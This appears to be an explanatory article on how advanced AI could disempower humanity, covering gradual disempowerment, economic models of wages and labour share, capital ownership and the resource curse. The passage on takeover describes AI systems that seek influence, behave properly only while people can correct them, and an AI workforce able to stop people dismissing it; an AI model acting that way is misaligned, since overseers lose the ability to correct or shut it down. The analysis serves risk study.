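# Human Disempowerment by Advanced AI: Mechanisms and Proposed Safeguards

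## What human disempowerment means

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's practical ability to influence the outcomes that matter to them, such as what the economy produces, what the state does, and who uses force and against whom. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to a possible future in which machines do most of the work, give most of the advice and carry out most of the orders, while people, or nearly all of them, no longer control their own societies. This could happen abruptly, through a revolt of AI systems or a coup by the people who command them. It could also happen slowly, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, through many separate decisions to replace people with AI that each seem sensible to whoever makes them.

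People can lose influence without losing their lives or comfort, though these losses can happen together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people may be numerous and rich but have lost their influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of regaining it. Evidence for one endpoint is not evidence for another. For example, a disaster could kill much of humanity but leave the survivors in charge of whatever they rebuild.

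Poverty is also distinct from disempowerment. The poor majority of a working democracy can vote out its government, while well-fed subjects may have no way to remove a ruler who needs neither their taxes nor their service.

Ordinary dependence on technology is harder to distinguish from disempowerment. City dwellers rely on power grids and payment networks that they could not repair and mostly do not understand, yet few would say this disempowers them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that people keep meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as they can use suitable institutions to challenge decisions, change the goals and revise the arrangement.

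### Can people still revise the arrangement?

A town might let an AI system plan its bus routes. If the council can overrule the system, switch suppliers or go back to human planners, it has delegated a task and kept its power. But if the planners have retired, only the system can read the records, and every neighbouring town's timetable depends on the system's output, the council still has its legal authority but is much less able to use it.

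Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of control as disempowerment only if it is irreversible. Dependence, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not qualify. Failure to recover control by a particular date does not show that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that it is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible, and figures on how much work AI does are not enough to show this.

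Sienicki and Sienicki put the point in notation. Let $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. Let $E_{\text{agency}}$ be the permanent loss of that influence and $F$ some hazardous process, such as the steady transfer of decisions to AI. Then

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

is the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given that the process happens. The two quantities can diverge. People under a short-lived emergency government have a low $H$ and perhaps a high $Q$. A contented public whose ministries are dismissing the last officials able to work without AI may have a high $H$ and a falling $Q$, and gradual disempowerment would look more like this. Neither quantity has a calibrated scale, as Sienicki and Sienicki concede, so the notation sorts questions without measuring anything.

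It does expose one common omission. Let $E$ be any of the three permanent endpoints, $C$ a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. The total risk is

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \cap C^{c}).$$

The last term covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment. Anyone who estimates AI risk by adding up only the risks of disasters is treating that term as zero, perhaps without noticing.

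Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want), gave two reasons on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to reverse their disempowerment. He imagined that they had delegated their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workforce would be strong enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, draws an analogy to some ants that feed on acacia trees, which eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. The thought experiment and the analogy illustrate how people could become locked in, but they don't show whether people would act before that happened.

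### Explicit and implicit control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the gradual case. It starts from the idea that people influence institutions in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control is the influence people have because institutions need their work, taxes and obedience, whether or not anyone is trying to steer.

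Their everyday example is a cup of coffee. A customer who refuses a brand because of how it treats its farmers is exercising explicit control. But the shop has coffee to sell because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living and the customer has money to pay them, which she has mainly because somebody needs her work. This is implicit control, and it works even if nobody along the chain cares about her. If her work were no longer needed and she had no other income, those people would have less reason to supply her, and her boycott would matter less because she would have less money to withhold. A good deal of explicit control seems to depend on implicit control in this way.

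States also depend on people. They need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

The paper slightly blurs the line between explicit and implicit control. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice as explicit when they state their thesis, but treat everyday purchases as implicit when they discuss the economy. They seem to base the distinction on intention, so that buying coffee because one wants coffee is implicit control, while buying it to change the coffee trade is explicit. They also remark that the importance of implicit control is hard to see because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. That is a fair point, but it is awkward for their argument because it also means that history holds no full test of what happens when implicit control is gone.

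### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Under relative disempowerment, people live well but control less and less of society. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly while wages shrink towards zero as a share of it. People live on investments, public transfers or a basic income. More and more economic activity, such as the construction of enormous computing facilities, serves ends that no person chose. The political counterpart is a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, where elections still take place but decide very little.

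Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity could no longer direct its resources toward its own purposes. They do not claim that living standards would have to fall below today's, and many people might accept the loss of control if their living standards held up.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. In the economic version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People can't afford necessities, even though society is richer than ever and virtual entertainment costs almost nothing. In the political version, law becomes too complex for anyone to understand without AI, and the state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat. Kulveit and colleagues compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them.

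The milder condition matters partly because it leaves people exposed to the harsher one. Someone who lives on a payment she cannot defend will receive it only as long as whoever controls it keeps paying. The payments might never stop, but she has lost her protection if they do.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as to AI systems, and their argument runs as follows.

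1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that on the whole give them what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things sustain it: the deliberate actions of people, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. As that need shrinks, both explicit and implicit control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Some existing incentives already favour outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
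5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can worsen trouble in the rest. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy makes money.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and especially if it happens everywhere together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they may be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends only on the premise that today's institutions serve people to some degree and could serve them much less. It does not require that these institutions always give people everything they want, and it does not depend on whether they are ethical or just.

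A reader can accept the first four claims and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on the fifth and sixth claims to show that weaker human influence would lead to permanent loss. That step fails if a government that still answers to its voters can repair what goes wrong in the economy, and critics of the thesis have focused on this possibility. The paper offers no experiment or forecast that could settle the matter. The version presented at a major machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), was a position paper, a format for defending a thesis.

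### Three routes

Gradual replacement is one of three ways people could lose control. The three ways differ in whether anyone intends the outcome and whether the AI systems obey.

People can lose control to AI through competition, even if nobody intends it and every system does just what its owner asks. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, from CBS News, describes a hammer manufacturer who wants to keep her workers, whose families she has known for years. A competitor buys robots and AI software that make hammers all night at a fraction of the cost. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must do the same or go out of business. Critch and Russell imagine this process ending in a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another with materials, buildings, transport and machines, and need nothing from people. In their story, the web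 forms because automation makes companies faster, and fast companies prefer to trade with other fast companies.

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people responsible for them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how training could cause this by accident. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence for itself would perform well because that is how it gets more responsibility. It would behave properly only as long as people could correct it.

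In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses obedient AI systems to take power illegitimately. Because the danger comes from obedience, work that makes AI systems follow instructions more faithfully may make a coup easier, even though it should reduce the risk of a takeover by AI. Such work does little about competition between companies. The loss of control in a coup is just as real for everyone outside the ruling group, although one might object that this is not *human* disempowerment, since some humans end up with more power than anyone has ever had. A single number for humanity's influence, like the $H$ of Sienicki and Sienicki, cannot settle that objection, and they acknowledge that it leaves the distribution of influence unresolved.

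A handover of control can lead to a takeover. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to gain their position at first by being useful. In the discussion under his post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that soft words like "influence" obscured the outcome, in which AI systems control armed force. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

### Where the idea came from

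Early forms of all three routes appear in *Existential Risks* (2002) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, so the definition covers some futures in which nobody dies. His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over, a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, and a slow erosion of human values through evolutionary competition. He thought the erosion might take a relatively long time, but warned that near-term choices could determine whether it happened.

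In Christiano's post, the slow version could happen much sooner, because it needs only machine learning that is very good at hitting measurable targets. A police force can cut reported crime without preventing any, and a company can raise its profit by manipulating its customers. AI would widen this gap between what people can measure and what they want, until human intentions no longer determined society's course. Even so, Christiano added in the comments that the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker.

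Critch and Russell then shifted the focus from a single disobedient machine to dealings among many companies, where no one in particular is responsible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) named the two kinds of risk "decisive" and "accumulative". A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, while an accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, but theirs needs neither a trigger nor a collapse, so factories could still be running at the end of it.

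### AI agents in late 2026

All three routes become more plausible with AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A simple chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent chooses an intermediate step, takes it, looks at the result and continues without a person approving each stage. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against confusing an agent's freedom with its reliability. A company can give broad permissions to an agent that handles long tasks badly, or tightly restrict a very capable one.

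CBS News reports that by 2026 Meta, Google and OpenAI were all offering assistants meant to take over parts of people's work and daily business. It says AI increasingly excels in fields including advanced mathematics, science, programming, writing and art, and describes robots that build houses or pack boxes better than people as a future possibility. Test scores in such fields can overstate or understate what agents can do in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a high mark on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan, use tools and finish a job reliably, and several middling abilities may achieve a lot when combined in a good workflow. The scores also do not show how much authority people have handed over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money those systems spend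 without supervision.

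## How replacing human work could reduce economic power

Most adults do work that other people need, and being able to withhold it gives them influence as workers. An employer who depends on her staff has to pay them enough to stay and has a reason to listen when they object to something the company does, since they can quit or strike. Their wages also give them influence as consumers, since companies make what people with money will buy. Much of this influence is the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

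Wages and the labour share both measure workers' economic influence, but they can move in opposite directions. The wage determines what a worker can buy. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, determines how much weight wage earners have among all buyers. If wages double while the economy grows a hundredfold, workers can buy more overall, but the owners of the machines will usually outbid them for anything in fixed supply, such as a house by the sea. A falling labour share would therefore indicate relative disempowerment even if wages never fell.

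### Why wages could rise and then fall

Economists who study automation usually divide work into tasks rather than jobs. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide it much more finely, into small mental operations such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. A job like teaching economics combines a great many of these operations. Korinek and Suh rank them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can perform every operation below a certain threshold, which rises exponentially as computers improve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when the threshold passes the hardest task that people can do.

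New occupations do not protect workers from automation in this framework, because Korinek and Suh treat a new job as a new combination of old operations. For example, prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, hardly existed before those systems did. But people could already do each of its steps, which are deciding what they want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again.

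Let $\Phi$ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital (the machines) and $L$ the amount of labour. In every task within the machines' reach, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labour. While labour is scarce, people do only what machines cannot, so each automated task gets $K/\Phi$ units of capital and each remaining task gets $L/(1-\Phi)$ units of labour. Labour stays scarce as long as

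$$\frac{K}{\Phi} > \frac{L}{1-\Phi}.$$

Further automation spreads the machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. Once the two sides are equal, some people return to tasks that machines can also do, and an extra worker is worth exactly as much as an extra machine.

Tasks in this economy complement each other, so more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. A restaurant with ten extra cooks and no waiters, for example, serves few dinners. When machines do more of the easy tasks, the hard ones become more valuable, which helps workers at first. But displaced workers also move into the hard tasks and push down pay there. Korinek and Suh prove that, for a given stock of capital, further automation raises wages when the level of automation is low and reduces them when it is high.

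Their simplest numerical example has one unit of capital, one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another, and values below 1 mean that tasks are complements. Their formulas give these results, where 1 is the wage when machines do nothing.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
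| 25% | 1.60 | 1.44 | 90% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% or more | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The wage peaks at about 1.46, when machines can do 29% of the tasks, while the labour share falls from the start. Korinek and Suh also work through a case with ten units of capital and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. In that case, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Rising wages in that economy would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

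Workers could keep collective bargaining power long after their wages collapse. Suppose that machines in the example can do 60% of the tasks. If one worker quits, output doesn't fall, because other workers can take over her tasks and machines can take over theirs. But if all workers stopped at once, the remaining 40% of tasks would go undone and, on these assumptions, output would fall to zero. Workers could threaten this until machines could do every task. This offers limited reassurance, since badly paid people with no savings cannot strike for long, and the model does not include unions or picket lines.

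The table holds the stock of machines fixed. In practice, high returns encourage people to build more machines, which makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it. In the "business-as-usual" version, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining ones each year. Wages and output then rise forever at about the pace of the past century. Two AGI versions assume that there is a hardest human task and that machines become able to do it in either 20 years or 5. The economy grows around ten times faster than under business as usual, but wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that this collapse comes before automation is complete. In the last version, a burst of automation leaves a long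 tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but they recover once people have built enough machines.

The 20-year and 5-year figures are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from an estimate the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. So the simulations can't predict whether or when wages will fall. They show how much the outcome depends on the few hardest tasks, and nobody has good data on those.

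People might choose to keep humans in some jobs, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs." With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were technically able to do every task. Slower automation would also raise wages, but the amount of lost output would grow over time. Average wages can be misleading, because when Korinek and Suh model workers with different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most of the workforce loses heavily.

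### Pay tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out where an economy would end up if computers could do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power grew without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who discloses that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Unless the amount of bottleneck work increases, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. Growing food, producing energy and moving goods are probably examples. Supplementary work is work that people value but that growth does not require, such as crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people still working alongside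 them, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

Pay then depends on the cost of computing. A person who does a job saves the computing a machine would have used. If her job takes $\alpha$ units of computing and each unit could produce $A$ units of output elsewhere, her work is worth $A\alpha$ to an employer. That value does not fall to zero, because computing always has other uses. But it does not keep up with the economy, because building another data centre does not change how much computing her job takes. Supplementary work pays less than $A\alpha$, because employers would hand it to machines if it paid more.

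In the simplest case, one unit of computing replaces one worker and each produces one unit of output. With $L$ workers and $Q$ units of computing, output is $L + Q$ and the wage is 1, so

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{L}{L+Q}.$$

Let $L = 1$. When $Q = 1$, output is 2 and workers receive 50% of it. When $Q = 99$, output is 100 and workers receive 1%. The economy has grown fiftyfold, but the wage is the same and buys as much as before. Because wage earners receive a much smaller share of income, companies have correspondingly less reason to cater to them. In this example, the labour share also equals the share of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working, which is half when $Q = 1$ and 1% when $Q = 99$. Restrepo's title refers to this. He writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would break down, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

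Replacing all human work could take a lot of computing. Restrepo's general formula replaces $L$ with the computing needed to reproduce everyone's work. For scale, he uses estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, the lowest of which is $10^{15}$ operations per second. At that rate, eight billion brains would come to about $8 \times 10^{24}$. Citing a 2023 estimate, he puts the capacity of all the world's computers at $10^{21}$, which is 8,000 times smaller. On these figures, even if working programs for every job were available tomorrow, labour could keep most of national income until computing had grown several thousandfold. However, a program may need much less computing than a brain does, in which case labour's share would fall sooner. Restrepo's long-run ceiling for computing is $10^{54}$ operations per second, and any estimate of human capacity is negligible by comparison.

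The result also assumes competitive markets and machines that can do physical work under a computer's direction. Restrepo expects enough computing to make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because no person had made it. Many people might agree about the diagnosis and still want a human therapist or judge. Such preferences change the result only if they protect bottleneck work rather than supplementary work. If growth required even one kind of work that machines could never do, pay for it would rise along with the economy, much as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual case, and the labour share would not have to vanish.

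Korinek and Suh describe a collapse in wages, while Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. In Korinek and Suh's simplified economy, the wage starts at 1 when machines do nothing, rises to a peak, and then falls back to 1. The collapse is the fall from that peak. Restrepo instead compares the final outcome with an economy that had no computing at all. A worker could therefore be better off than in Restrepo's baseline but much worse off than ten years earlier.

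Scarce physical resources are a more serious difference. Restrepo's proof that AGI can't make workers poorer as a group assumes that some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. But their zone would need land and energy, which the AI economy would also be bidding for. He concedes that the argument fails in that case, although he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources can stop growth and lower wages, which could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

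How disruptive the transition would be depends on whether computing or programs are scarce. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects people to move out of each task gradually, as machines become cheap enough to do it. If programs are scarce and computing is plentiful, a breakthrough could automate all of an occupation's remaining tasks at once, and its pay would drop suddenly to the cost of the computing needed to do its work.

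### Would owning capital be enough?

In the example with 99 units of computing, somebody receives the other 99% of income. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, people would be fifty times richer on average and would still do all the spending. One objection to the whole argument is therefore that people could lose their jobs but keep their influence as owners.

Workers own some capital through their savings, which help pay for automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI systems can pay for further automation without workers' savings. Until then, automation that cuts wages also cuts the savings that finance it, so a very rapid wave could run out of money. In the model, the economy can move closer to breakaway even when the next step of automation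 lowers output, because that step shifts income toward the owners of AI. Investors who see wages shrinking also start relying less on workers' savings while they are still useful, so ordinary savers could lose their importance to investors while they still have savings.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that even those who start with all the capital would probably not keep their position. His evidence is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution. The new factories and railways needed enormous investment, which put the aristocracy in a very strong position, yet within one or two centuries it had become a minor force.

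Millidge thinks this happened partly because capital changed its form. Farmland had been the safe and familiar investment, but the high returns went to people who built steel mills. Landowners could have spread their money across the new industries, but it is hard to invest in all of them. Even a modern index fund holds mostly large, established companies, while most of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new ones. Investors also can't tell in advance what a new venture is worth, so its founders keep some of the gain that the investors' money produces. Even investors who pick the right company have little say in running it, because the managers know far more about it than they do. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to widen when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their shareholders.

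Millidge calculates that if the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold $0.99^n$ of the economy after $n$ rounds, or about half after 69. He believes that newcomers take more than half of the new value in practice. If the owners' share halved each time, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds. These calculations assume that each round replaces nearly all existing wealth. If the economy only doubled in each round, losing 1% of the new value would reduce the owners' share by about 0.5%, so the decline would take about twice as long.

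Readers of Millidge's post disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and another answered that most noble families are no longer among the rich, so the survivors are a misleading sample. Neither had good figures. I think a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on figures, is that the aristocrats lost out because the industrialists worked for themselves. If an aristocracy with most of the capital had had AI systems that were as able as the industrialists and wholly loyal, it could have used them to build the mills and kept the profits.

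 The reader who raised it was assuming that someone had solved alignment at a competitive cost.

The dispute is about who receives the value that the original owners lose. In the Industrial Revolution, other people received it. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if the value went to AI systems that kept what they earned. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, sees no reason why competition would cause this. An owner can let her AI systems make money without any supervision and still collect the profit. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to people. If they do earn wages, Davidson expects these to fall to subsistence level, because anyone can quickly produce more computing power. Millidge partly agrees, since he sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents, but he expects some to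 appear through mistakes, malice or gradual increases in autonomy.

Davidson argues that AI systems would choose investments for people, as venture capitalists do for their clients today. A commenter on Davidson's notes replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. A company's stock-market listing removes this barrier, but usually after much of its growth has happened. The legal barrier restricts AI systems at least as much as people, so it better explains why a few investors would pull ahead of everyone else than why AI systems would.

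The worry about security of property is harder to answer. Kulveit replied to Davidson that people in rich countries think of property rights as stable, when they depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends entirely on the state. One reason is that wages are a fallback. A worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing, and in an economy without wages everyone is in the pensioner's position. Whether a state would keep protecting people whose work and taxes it no longer needed is a separate question.

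Good advice and secure property would still not help people who start with nothing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reports an argument that if everyone had an equally good AI adviser, everyone would earn the same rate of return, and today's inequality would become permanent. Nobody could catch up by working or founding a business, because AI would do both.

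Countries could also lose ownership of much of their capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the United Kingdom that uses AI owned by foreign companies. The country pays about an eighth of its national output in licence fees each year, and the foreign owners use their surplus to buy its capital legally. They end up with about 70% of the capital stock, or nearly all of it if the fees grow as automation advances. Wossnig stresses that these numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

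Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated, and objects only to the claim that all of humanity would lose it. The difference between his view and Millidge's may not matter much to someone with a small pension and no shares.

### What the labour market shows so far

The labour share in the United States was falling well before modern AI. It fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official statistics cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). Economists have blamed technology, globalisation, dominant companies, weaker unions and demographic change. Some of the shift may have little to do with machines. Wossnig cites the economist Matthew Rognlie, who attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing and companies' price markups.

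Autor and Kausik argue that the decline in the labour share was, on the whole, good for pay. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. A lower share reduces the wage directly, but automation that lowers the share also raises output per hour, and this gain can be larger than the loss. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by about 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They reach the same conclusion for eleven other industrial countries, but with shorter and noisier data.

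If Autor and Kausik are right, wages in today's economies are still on the rising side of Korinek and Suh's hump. But their estimates assume competitive markets, and they say that if market power caused the labour share to fall, wages would simply fall too. Their American data end in 2019, before companies could deploy chatbots. The result also concerns only pay, and a country where wages rise while the labour share falls is still on the path to relative disempowerment. Autor and Kausik warn of political trouble if workers own little of the capital.

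Evidence from modern AI is less settled. Wossnig recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could remove a large share of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment above 10% within a few years. Amazon, Meta and UPS announced layoffs while spending on AI reached record levels. However, Amodei's warning is a forecast from someone who sells the technology, and companies may cut staff to pay for data centres or because software has replaced workers. In June 2026, Wossnig described the research as mixed on whether displacement was visible yet across the economy.

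National employment figures could miss the early stages of AI replacing human work, because young people starting office jobs are a small part of the workforce and a company can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. Figures on how many companies use AI do not distinguish tools that make employees more productive from tools that replace them. Average pay may be the worst guide. In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation can reduce both the number of jobs that people fill and total labour income while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

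## How states could stop depending on their citizens

Without wages, most people would rely on the state to protect their savings or pay them benefits. Governments do these things partly because they need their citizens, and AI could reduce that need.

### Why rulers have bargained with their citizens

For most of history, rulers could get money, soldiers and officials only from the people they ruled. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues hold that this need made states more inclusive. To compete economically, a state needed educated workers, and if it relied on ordinary recruits, it needed them to be willing to fight. These needs gave rulers reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites historians who trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to monarchs' attempts to raise taxes.

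Governments also need their citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the political scientist Margaret Levi, write that even basic functions such as collecting taxes rely on most people complying voluntarily. If a tax office had to send an officer to every household, it would spend much of what it collected. People who think the government is cheating them are more likely to cheat in return, so even a ruler who is safe in office loses some of their cooperation by treating them badly.

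This bargain has not always produced democracy. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found little evidence that taxation there had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts did not turn into pressure for democracy. Paying taxes gives people bargaining power, but what they gain from it seems to depend on many other factors.

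### The intelligence curse and the evidence from oil

AI could give governments a source of money that doesn't depend on most people's work. Companies that replaced their staff with AI would earn larger profits, and governments could tax those profits instead of wages. This would be a big change, because in 2022 corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

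Some writers on AI call this danger the "intelligence curse." They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people either because those people generate taxes or profits, or because they could threaten the organisations' hold on power. If AI did the work, the first reason would disappear. The state would have less reason to pay for schools, for example, even if parents still wanted human teachers, because educated children would no longer grow up to be valuable taxpayers.

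The "intelligence curse" is named after the "resource curse," the idea that oil and minerals can harm the countries that have them. A rentier state, which lives on income from a resource rather than on taxes, can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. If resource income makes governments less accountable, AI profits might too.

Ross tested the political part of this idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. After accounting for each country's income, earlier democracy score and several other characteristics, he found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to become less democratic over the next five years. In a country as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45% of national output, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Agricultural exports had no such effect, which fits the theory,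 since farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private sellers rather than the state.

His evidence that taxes explain the pattern was weaker. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. His measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies. A state funded entirely by taxes on AI companies would look like an ordinary tax-funded state in his data, so his test can't show whether such a state would still answer to its citizens.

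A more basic problem with comparing countries is that Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain why it is not a democracy. In a footnote, Ross reports that oil's effect was not statistically significant when he used a method that removes fixed differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that greater reliance on resources made them less democratic. In some of their tests, oil was associated with slightly more democracy.

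In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s but wrong about the decades since. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate as those without it. After 1980, those without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. This gap remained when Andersen and Ross controlled for fixed differences between countries.

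Andersen and Ross's explanation is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies controlled production and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove this caused the change. The size of the effect also depends on when they assume the change happened. A large rise in oil income, of about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

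Researchers disagree about how oil affects authoritarian governments. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) says there is robust evidence that petroleum makes them last longer. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the profits from AI. Private companies own most of the leading systems today, so the industry looks more like oil before 1970 than after it. A government that owned the systems, or taxed their profits heavily, would be closer to a modern rentier state. Taxing AI companies to fund payments to citizens would therefore protect people from poverty but also free the government from needing them.

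Norway is the usual counterexample. It was the sixteenth most oil-reliant country on Ross's list, yet it is rich and democratic, and its government saves oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Ross observes that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States, and Andersen and Ross note evidence from other studies that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies. Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are established democracies, so this evidence is probably the best reason to doubt the intelligence curse.

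Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because Norwegians still work. Oil supplies about 30% of the government's revenue, and most of the rest comes from an economy that needs people. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large resource income, but not that it would stay responsive to its citizens if hardly anyone's work mattered. Pensioners may be a better comparison. They mostly don't work or serve in the army, but politicians court them because they vote. However, pensioners live in societies that depend on their children, and no country has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people who neither work nor serve.

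### Officials and police who can refuse

A ruler with oil revenue still has to hire people to run the ministries and guard the palace, and those people have relatives and opinions of their own. AI could do much of that work as well as bring in revenue, which may be the most important difference between AI and oil.

Written rules leave a lot to the people who apply them. A benefits officer can overlook a form that arrives a day late, and a police officer can decide that a protest isn't worth breaking up. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this discretion protects the public. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups it recruits police and soldiers from, because its forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse orders. Automating the security forces would weaken both protections.

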